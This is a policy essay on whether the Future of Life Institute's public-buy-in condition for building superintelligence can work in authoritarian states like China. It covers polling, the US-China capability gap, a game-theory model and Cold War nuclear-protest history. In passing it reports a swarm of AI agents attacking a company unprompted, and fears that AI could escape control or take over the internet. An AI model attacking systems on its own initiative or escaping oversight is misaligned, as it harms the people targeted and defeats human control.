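# Public buy-in for superintelligence and authoritarian states

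## What does the buy-in condition demand, and what does it assume about a state?

Superintelligence means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they aim to build it, while many prominent scientists fear that it could escape human control or even cause human extinction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until the public supports the work and scientists broadly agree that it can go ahead safely.

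The requirement of public support, or buy-in condition, is fairly easy to picture in a country with elections and newspapers, but much harder in an authoritarian state, meaning one whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose rulers restrict the press and political organisation. China and the Gulf monarchies are such states. Anyone applying the condition there must first decide what counts as public support.

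### The statement and its poll

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes its whole demand in one sentence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". The definition of superintelligence given above comes from the statement's short preamble. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), set a slightly lower bar, defining superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. An AI system might meet this definition well before it met the preamble's, so the choice of definition affects when a ban would begin to restrict development.

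More than 70,000 people have signed the statement, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, five Nobel laureates and some Chinese computer scientists.

The institute released an opinion poll at the same time. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which closely matches the statement's superintelligence. It included examples, such as systems that design better AI systems, and a note that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. The firm then asked how such AI should be developed. The possible answers ranged from never to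 as quickly as possible. Those in between included developing it only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, and developing it through normal business processes.

Some 64% gave one of the two most cautious answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% said only once superintelligence is confirmed safe. The pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in".

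The other widely circulated figure, 5%, is less reliable than the 64%. Hardin described it as the share who support the status quo of unregulated development, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), these people wanted development "as quickly as possible". Someone content with the status quo could instead have picked normal business processes, and the two answers together total 16%. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which counts the ambiguous and the undecided as opponents.

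Even the 64% does not show support for the buy-in condition, because Bryson Gillette never asked whether public support should itself be a requirement. Respondents endorsed the safety condition or wanted no superintelligence at all, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took the figure as agreement with the statement. And 59% of them thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, so some might become less cautious if they heard of a Chinese breakthrough.

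### What the statement leaves undefined

The statement does not specify which public has to agree. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the press release that AI developers had never asked "humanity" for permission and added "We did", though the institute had asked Americans. "Public" could mean the people of the country where the developer works, the people of each country separately, or the world's population as a whole, and these meanings lead to very different answers about China.

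The condition also includes no measure of support. "Strong" might mean a majority in a poll, a supermajority in a referendum, or an act of a legislature. The choice matters because opinion on this subject varies with knowledge. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how well they understood what AI can already do. Among the high scorers, 72% were not bought in to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the low scorers. On these figures, a government that wanted a favourable result would do better with a badly informed public. Companies have an interest in a favourable result too, and support they won by persuading the public would presumably count as buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, recalled hearing colleagues there say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI with broadly human-level abilities).

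The statement also doesn't specify who decides when the condition has been met. When asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, Americans put international scientific organisations first and national government agencies a close second, and neither of these is the public whose buy-in is required.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected to this vagueness as soon as the statement appeared. In the exchange that Mowshowitz recorded, Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy would be much less pleasant to sign, because stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with essentially unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that it can be useful to declare a goal before working out the plan. Tegmark said that campaigners had demanded a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws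 are far easier to implement.

Tegmark's analogy is a reasonable defence of the statement in a democracy. Legislatures eventually settled what a child was, and voters who disliked the answer could elect different legislators. An authoritarian state has no legislature that voters can replace in this way. If the statement leaves public support to be defined later, the Chinese government will decide what it means in China.

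### Four requirements of consent

A public can consent to a technology only if people can learn what its developers propose and can say what they think. Someone must also count their views, and the result must be able to change the decision.

The public learns mainly from a free press, whose reporters can publish what a company or ministry would prefer to keep quiet, including evidence that a system is dangerous. Free association, the right to form groups the government does not control, matters more for speaking, because an isolated objector is easy to ignore and to punish. It also helps with counting people's views, because independent pollsters, unions and campaign groups can produce numbers the government did not choose. Elections also count views, by secret ballot, and are the main way for the public to change a decision against the rulers' wishes.

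Democracies do not meet all of this very well. A general election bundles AI with taxes, immigration and other issues, so people can rarely vote on superintelligence alone. When the statement came out, Transformer noted that the director of the White House science office had recently dismissed existential risk from AI and that the leading companies were carrying on regardless of public opinion. Two-thirds of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway. Americans had not used their power to overrule their government on this question.

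Authoritarian states can provide some of the things on the same list. State media can explain a new technology competently, though editors will leave out what the leadership does not want discussed. Officials may tolerate complaints about a local project while punishing anyone who organises a national campaign. Counting is perhaps the easiest part, since rulers who face no elections have their own reasons to find out what people think, and can commission surveys or invite comments on draft laws. Officials sometimes even give way to public anger. But such a state does not guarantee any of these things. Its rulers can withdraw any of them that becomes inconvenient, and a decision on superintelligence that they regarded as vital would be a likely time to do so.

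The requirements also depend on one another. A careful survey is of little use if respondents have heard only one side, or if they worry about who will read their answers. So a state that meets two of the four requirements may be less than halfway to consent.

### Three readings for an authoritarian state

On one reading, an authoritarian state cannot meet the condition. Without elections and a free press, there is no way to establish real public support, so the ban never lifts there unless the political system changes. This reading is the closest to the text, which sets no date for the ban to lapse. But the Chinese government would have to accept a permanent ban on itself and a temporary one on the United States, and it is hard to imagine any government signing that.

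On a looser reading, the condition could be met without elections, for example through surveys, formal consultation, the approval of scientists, or the agreement of the people whose support the ruler needs. This gives Beijing a way to comply, which makes an agreement between the two countries easier to imagine. But a government eager to build superintelligence would usually be running the survey or choosing the scientists, so much depends on whether outsiders can check the substitute.

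One could also hold that the condition does not apply to authoritarian states. Citizens of democracies would demand that their own governments get public buy-in, while China would have to satisfy only the scientific condition. Some signatories already talk as if the scientific condition is the main one. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, called the statement "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" and did not mention the public, whereas Bengio said that the public needs a much stronger say. Exempting authoritarian states invites the asymmetry objection, which holds that a buy-in condition would restrain democracies and leave authoritarian rivals free to build.

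The condition can be read strictly, so that China can never meet it, or in the opposite way, so that it does not apply to China. Without enforcement, the two readings have much the same effect, because Chinese laboratories build superintelligence when they are able to, while American ones wait for voters to approve. Anyone who favours the strict reading therefore needs to explain how the condition would be enforced, which the statement does not do.

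### Which states matter, and how close China is

The United States and China matter because their companies build the most capable AI models. The Gulf monarchies, chiefly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, matter as host states, meaning states with computers for advanced AI on their territory, whoever owns or uses them. Their rulers can grant or refuse the land and electricity a developer needs without asking residents.

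Doubts that China is trying to build anything like superintelligence were once common but have weakened. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, cited a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting which showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, has the same aim. China's political leaders may not share it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that Xi Jinping treats AI mainly as a tool for improving a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders have not come to see every advance as a step towards AGI. If Sheehan is right, the laboratories would lose more from a ban than the government would.

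Estimates of China's distance from the frontier in 2026 range from almost nothing to about eight months. A good deal of the spread comes from the choice of unit. Business Today (2026) reported the conclusion of Stanford University's AI Index that the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state press, put the difference at around 3% in October. Measured in time, the lag is easier to see:

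| Who measured | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | General capabilities since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute | Offensive cyber skills of one Chinese model released in October 2026 | About 4 months, going by release dates |

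These results do not necessarily conflict with the percentages, since a small difference in test scores can take months to close. Months are more useful for judging a ban, because they measure how long a rival would need to catch up with a developer that had stopped. Four to eight months is a fair summary of the gap in late 2026. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, so China has followed closely but has not yet led.

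A ban in China would have to cover many companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described the American frontier as a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese firms produce competitive models. One is the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

The size of the gap also depends partly on what Americans do. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. One method is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making this harder, and on 19 November a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Sources quoted in The Business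 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that the Chinese developer Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. They also said that Moonshot expected to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing.

For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separated the capabilities that China produces with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States. An American halt would not affect the first group, but Chinese developers would have no newer American models to distil.

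## Would the condition tie the hands only of democracies?

With a lead of four to eight months, American developers could stop for less than a year before Chinese developers caught up, or somewhat longer if the Chinese companies had no new American models to copy. But the buy-in condition has no time limit. American voters might take five years to decide about superintelligence, or might never agree to it, and the asymmetry objection is about what China would do in the meantime.

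### The objection in steps

Applied to public consent, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A buy-in condition restrains a government only if its public can refuse and make the refusal stick.
2. The American public can do this and the Chinese public cannot.
3. So American developers would have to wait while Chinese developers carried on.
4. Chinese developers would then build superintelligence first.
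5. That would be worse for the world's democracies than a race in which both countries build.
6. Democracies should therefore reject the condition.

Thompson often hears a shorter version in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. People who argue this way may be quite worried about losing control of AI. They think if America stopped alone, the danger would remain and China would be in charge of it.

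The second premise is only partly true of the United States, where AI developers already face some public restraint without any buy-in condition. Voters have not stopped any company from pursuing superintelligence, but they have begun to obstruct the data centres it would run in. State lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), because residents object to the electricity costs, water use and noise. In Pennsylvania, a data-centre developer now needs local approval before the state's environmental regulator will review a permit application.

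### The dispute over pacing

The objection came up constantly in September 2026, in the argument over *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted companies to improve AI more slowly, because AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

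Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified. The plan included neither a ban nor a public veto, though Amodei thought slower progress would leave more time for public debate.

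*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. In remarks quoted in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026), Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked for the government's help with international coordination.

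Donald Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and said that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and anyone who believes it is a hoax has little reason to hold back, whatever China does. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, relied more heavily on the comparison with China. In June he had called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and shortly before the essay appeared he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would lose the competitive edge to China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

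Several commentators agreed. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) said that pacing AI globally would mean "ceding the American edge", and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought that Trump's instinct was correct. Thiessen (2026) developed the argument furthest, in *The AI danger that matters most?*. Thiessen wrote that during the Cold War the United States could always catch up in missiles by building them faster, and quoted Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, on why AI is different. Better AI helps to build still better AI, so a country that falls behind might never catch up.

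David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, instead accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning using rules to hold back newer competitors. He also said that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. That argument does not depend on China, but it does little to address what happens when one developer stops and the others carry on.

Amodei accepts much of the asymmetry objection. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. So he disagrees with Thiessen mainly about whether America can slow down without losing its lead, and the chip controls are part of his case that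 it can. Beijing rejected his proposals. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue about testing models and reporting incidents, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) records no commitment to slow down.

### A game with two states

A small model helps show when the objection is right. Two states each choose once whether to build superintelligence or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. Whether one state builds or both do, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each loses 100. If there is no disaster, a state that builds alone gains 20 and the other loses 30, but if both build, each loses 5 from the expense and tension of the race. If both hold back, each gets 0.

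If the rival builds, a state that holds back expects a payoff of −100*p* − 30(1 − *p*), and one that builds expects −100*p* − 5(1 − *p*). The disaster term is the same in both because the rival has already created the risk. Building is therefore better by 25(1 − *p*), which is positive unless disaster is certain.

If the rival holds back, the state gets 0 by holding back too. Building alone gets it 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 20 − 120*p*, which is more than 0 only if *p* is below 1/6, or about 17%. Above that level, the state does better by holding back.

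| Choices | Expected result if *p* is 10% | Expected result if *p* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds alone | 8 for the builder, −37 for the other | −16 for the builder, −51 for the other |
| Both build | −14.5 each | −33.5 each |

At 10% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building, regardless of what the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had both held back. At 30% each state wants to do what the other does, so there are two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and a race.

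Now suppose that American voters refuse their consent and the United States has to hold back. China then has a rival that is not building, so China's decision depends only on its own estimate of the danger. If Chinese leaders put *p* at 10%, they build. Americans who put it at 30% then expect −51, instead of the −33.5 they would expect from a race. But if Chinese leaders also put it at 30%, they hold back too, and the United States loses nothing by its restraint. The third and fourth premises of the objection therefore amount to a claim that the Chinese government is not very afraid of superintelligence.

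The threshold is the lone builder's gain divided by the sum of that gain and 100. It is 1/6 here because the gain was set at 20. A gain of 100 would raise it to one half, and a gain of 5 would lower it to just under 5%. People who believe that superintelligence would bring permanent dominance should therefore expect a rival to run large risks to get it.

That belief is open to doubt. Carnegie Endowment researcher Matt Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma with China is real but that he doubts a superintelligence would give it a "decisive strategic advantage". He said nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that superintelligence would let China disable America's nuclear forces. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in a frontier model turns into military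 domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. Brose's argument also contains a tension, because the self-improving AI that might make a lead permanent is also what Amodei fears could outrun human control. A bigger prize therefore probably comes with a higher *p*.

### How worried is China?

No Chinese leader has published a probability of catastrophe, so the evidence is indirect. The day after Amodei's essay, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own essay on the dangers of AI. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his main concern was social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could undermine, followed by cyberthreats. He did not mention human extinction, as he presumably would have if he thought there was a one in six chance of catastrophe.

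The same month, however, China released the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents and self-improving AI. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia University, said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Amodei and the Chinese government have more common ground than people might assume. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia was less hopeful, saying that Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and would not accept a pause designed by American companies.

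Chinese developers may be less cautious than their government. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow the solutions American laboratories find to safety and control problems. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that Chinese researchers tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world. Researchers who expect slow progress will probably think there is time to fix mistakes.

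I think this evidence puts China below the threshold if the game's numbers are about right, but no one could measure how far below.

### What the game leaves out

The model assumes that a second builder adds no risk. In practice a race would tempt both sides to cut back on testing, so *p* should be higher when both build. Suppose a lone builder has a 20% chance of causing disaster. If a race raised that chance above about 41%, it would be better to hold back even if the rival was building. The objection's advice to race whenever China races therefore holds only if racing doesn't make disaster much more likely.

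States also rarely know what a rival is doing. At a *p* of 20%, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is less than a 17% chance that the other is secretly building. At 30%, that threshold rises to 48%. Verification matters most when the danger seems moderate, because fear of the disaster then doesn't outweigh fear of the rival.

Building alone is worth less if Chinese agents can steal an American model or Chinese companies can distil it. The American lead is then worth less than 20, and China's loss is smaller than 30.

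### How much time a lead in computing buys

The two states start level in the game, but in reality the United States has far more computing power than China. Parrack (2026), writing for the research group Forethought in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, put the American advantage at about nine to one. Parrack considered a cap on the computing power that laboratories use for research, with companies still free to deploy their models. Under this cap, the United States might lose its few months' lead in research, but it would keep a lead of several years in computing. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could do roughly nine times as much work as China with nine times the chips.

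The difference in chip production is even larger. Huawei will have only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited in an Anthropic policy paper, The Decoder reported. Anthropic argued in the paper that stricter action on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety.

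Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion about safety rules in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and that the rules under discussion would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model. That would reduce America's advantage from tenfold to about 9.8-fold. Selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about twofold, and Alexander complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, supported such sales. This inconsistency suggests that China is not always their main concern, though it doesn't make the asymmetry objection wrong.

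These are good arguments for modest rules and pacing, but they give less support to the buy-in condition, which could stop the most advanced work altogether. A lead of one to two years is enough for a serious public debate or a negotiation, but it would run out under an indefinite ban. If China did build superintelligence first, a larger number of weaker American models might not help much.

### Can tied hands help a negotiator?

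However, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by losing the freedom to give way. If the other side knows that a president can accept any deal, it will press for more. But if Congress has fixed the president's position by law and will not meet again in time to change it, the other side has to accept that position or go without a deal.

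In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation as a game on two levels, in which leaders bargain with each other and must then get the result approved at home. He called the set of agreements that would win approval the win-set. A small win-set makes talks more likely to fail, but it can also bring better terms, because the negotiator can credibly say that voters would reject anything worse. Putnam thought dictators were at a disadvantage because they can't credibly say that their public would reject a deal.

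A buy-in condition might therefore help an American negotiator, who could tell Beijing that Congress would never approve a treaty without inspections. But if the public refuses to build superintelligence whatever China does, China gets what it wants before the talks begin. The condition helps only if voters will oppose building while China holds back and allow it if China builds. In the game, a Chinese government that believed this would expect a payoff of 0 from mutual restraint and −5 − 95*p* from a race, so it would prefer restraint at any level of danger. The threat to build works only if Americans can detect Chinese building early enough to respond, which is another reason a lead in computing is useful.

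China would also have to make promises that Americans could believe. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders who make a public threat and then back down lose support at home. The risk of these "audience costs" makes a threat more credible, and Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs.

Jessica Weeks disputed this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that an autocrat can also face audience costs if powerful insiders can act together against the leader, if they dislike backing down, and if foreigners can see that the leader is at risk. In her tests on international disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions included personal dictatorships, where the leader has left nobody able to organise a punishment. How far Weeks's result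 applies to China depends on whether the country under Xi Jinping is still a party-run state or has moved towards personal rule.

Protests by ordinary people can also help an authoritarian government signal its intentions. Jessica Chen Weiss, in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), compared two crises between China and the United States. The Chinese government allowed protests in 1999, after American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Allowing protests showed resolve, because they can turn against the government. Preventing them showed that it wanted a settlement.

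Most of this research is about threats, whereas a ban on superintelligence would need promises of restraint. The difference matters because a leader can be punished for breaking a promise only if somebody finds out. An American company that secretly broke a ban would have to worry about employees talking to reporters, while a Chinese company would have less to fear from the press. The Chinese officials best placed to punish the leadership might also have approved the project. Nationalist protest seems unlikely to hold China to a ban, since people angry with the United States would be more likely to demand that China catch up.

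### Would American voters wait if China didn't?

The objection assumes that American voters would keep refusing superintelligence while China built it. The best recent evidence on this is Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among those aged 65 and over, 56% gave one of the top two answers, compared with 26% of those under 30. Republicans were also more likely to do so than Democrats, by 54% to 34%.

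These answers suggest that many voters care about the race, and so does Bryson Gillette's poll, in which 59% called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI. But someone can want America to lead and still oppose superintelligence. A better test would be to ask people whether they would support a ban if China joined it, and then whether they would still support it if China refused.

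If a large share of voters did change their minds in the second case, the condition would restrain the United States less than its critics fear, because news of Chinese progress would produce the missing support. That support might come too slowly, since the lead is measured in months, or too easily, since many voters already believe China is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. A company that wanted permission to build could gain much of the support it needed by telling voters that China was winning.

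## What happened when public pressure on nuclear arms was free on only one side?

The asymmetry objection is older than the debate about AI. In the early 1980s, millions of Americans and West Europeans campaigned against new nuclear missiles. Critics said the protests would weaken only the West, because Soviet citizens could not freely protest against their own government's missiles. A few Soviet citizens tried to start an independent peace movement, and the police sent some of them to psychiatric hospitals. If one-sided public pressure generally helps the side without it, the Soviet Union should have gained.

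### The freeze and the Euromissiles

At the end of 1979, several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. As Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if the Soviet Union had to stop as well. Her proposal for a "freeze", which the groups published in April 1980, called on both countries to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Its terms addressed the objection that one side would be stopping alone, but of the two publics, only the American one was free to campaign for it.

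On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and 1 million people demonstrated in New York, according to the International Disarmament Institute. That autumn a nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, and it lost in only one state and three localities. About 18 million people voted, 60% of them in favour, according to Nukewatch's *New York City, 1982*. Support averaged 72% across five national polls in 1983.

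Protesters in Western Europe opposed particular missiles. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles there, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles, in response to the SS-20, a new Soviet medium-range missile. It also offered to negotiate. On 22 October 1983 about 1 million West Germans demonstrated against the missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *European peace protesters, buoyed by weekend marches, aim to keep momentum*, though Time's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* put the number at 700,000. At least 200,000 people marched in London the same day. A paper from Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, cited polls in which 75% of Germans opposed deploying the Pershing II that winter.

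Neither the American freeze movement nor the British campaign against cruise missiles got what it asked for. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan won re-election against a Democratic Party that had put the freeze in its platform. British voters re-elected a Conservative government in June 1983, although CND says polls showed clear majorities against cruise missiles. Large majorities on a single question were not enough to change policy, even in countries with free elections.

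Reagan said that a nuclear freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail", and that "foreign agents" had helped to start the movement for it. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet government directed or manipulated the movement. This answered the second accusation but not the first, because a sincere American movement could still have helped Moscow.

### Peace campaigning in the Soviet Union

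The Soviet government clearly hoped to benefit. Its official peace organisation, the Soviet Peace Committee, wrote to CND in October 1983 proposing that they work together to stop the NATO missiles, but it did not campaign against the Soviet SS-20. In its letters, also in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the committee claimed that 800,000 people had attended a peace rally in Moscow, a figure the archive calls highly exaggerated.

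In June 1982, eleven people announced an independent group, the Moscow Group for Establishing Trust, at the flat of the artist Sergei Batovrin. Their founding appeal, translated in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Documents of the Soviet Groups to Establish Trust* (1984), proposed that ordinary Soviet and American citizens join politicians in disarmament talks as equals, and it criticised neither government. The group also collected suggestions from the public, including exchanges of children between Soviet and American families and an independent commission to survey opinion in both countries.

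Within days the authorities had put three members under house arrest and cut off their telephones. Batovrin was in a psychiatric hospital by August, according to reports collected by Stead and Grunberg (1982). Two years later police detained about 50 members at once (The Christian Science Monitor, *50 members of peace group arrested in Soviet Union*). The group claimed a thousand supporters in Moscow. Nobody could find out how many other people agreed with it, because the government never allowed the independent survey.

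Some Western campaigners saw the imbalance and tried to correct it. In April 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson and others launched the European Nuclear Disarmament (END) appeal, which called for the removal of nuclear weapons from all of Europe, "from Poland to Portugal", including the Soviet SS-20s. Its supporters sought out independent activists in the Soviet bloc, and END co-published Stead and Grunberg's pamphlet about the Moscow group. These efforts answered the charge of bias, but they gave Soviet citizens no way to put pressure on their own government.

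### The Soviet Union stops testing

The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks in Geneva. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same, and he extended the halt until February 1987.

The Soviet government, which faced no voters, stopped testing for about 18 months while the United States continued under Reagan. Reagan's officials argued that the Soviet Union had just finished deploying a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test its own, and that nobody could verify a halt.

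The argument about verification was weak. According to the American physicist von Hippel, who took part in these events, a seismic array in Norway detected a half-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet test site in 1979, from 4,000 kilometres away and during an earthquake elsewhere (von Hippel, 2013). To show this publicly, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov suggested that a private group could monitor the sites if the American government would not. He and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed on a plan in May 1986, and American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their instruments that July.

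Several members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, disliked letting foreigners in while the United States offered nothing in return. After the meeting, Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the project should go ahead, and Velikhov replied that the Americans had already arrived.

The visit had an effect in Washington, where the House passed a measure in August 1986 to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union also refrained (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*). The Senate took another six years to agree, and by then the Soviet Union had long since resumed testing. Soviet restraint eventually helped bring about American restraint, but much too slowly to be of use in a race measured in months.

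### The INF Treaty and its causes

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up about twice as many as the United States, and historians disagree about why. So the side without free protest made the larger concession, the opposite of what the asymmetry objection implies.

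Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that networks of scientists, doctors and peace activists changed Soviet policy by bringing ideas and information into a closed society. Centralisation helped them, because a Soviet scientist whom the leader trusted could change policy with one conversation, while an American scientist had to compete with many other groups for the government's attention. One such Soviet scientist, Velikhov, had been close to Gorbachev since accompanying him to Britain in 1984. Evangelista had argued in an earlier article, *The paradox of state strength* (1995), that these networks could campaign more freely but achieved less once Soviet politics opened up after 1989.

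The scientists' influence did not depend entirely on Gorbachev. According to von Hippel's 1989 article in Physics Today, talks with American scientists helped persuade the Soviet government to stop testing anti-satellite weapons in August 1983, under Yuri Andropov, who was not considered a liberal. But many accounts of this influence come from participants, who may remember their own part as larger than it was.

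A second explanation is Western military pressure, and Gorbachev's own statements support it. In an interview with The Moscow Times (2012), he said that deploying Soviet medium-range missiles had been a mistake because it allowed the United States to put Pershing IIs within five minutes' flight of Moscow. Savranskaya and Blanton report in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that he described the Pershing IIs to colleagues as "a gun pressed to our temple". If the protesters had won in 1983, NATO would have had no Pershing IIs to trade away. A buy-in condition would probably have kept the missiles out of West Germany, if the polls CND cited were accurate. This is the episode's best evidence for the asymmetry objection.

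In the case of the American missile-defence programme, which critics called Star Wars, restraint in a democracy by contrast made it easier for its rival to compromise. Gorbachev had refused to agree to missile cuts unless the United States limited the programme, and Reagan would not. But Congress became sceptical and restricted it to research, which made it look less threatening. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the two issues, in a memorandum that the National Security Archive (2019) describes as the most powerful argument for doing so. Gorbachev soon agreed, and the INF Treaty followed.

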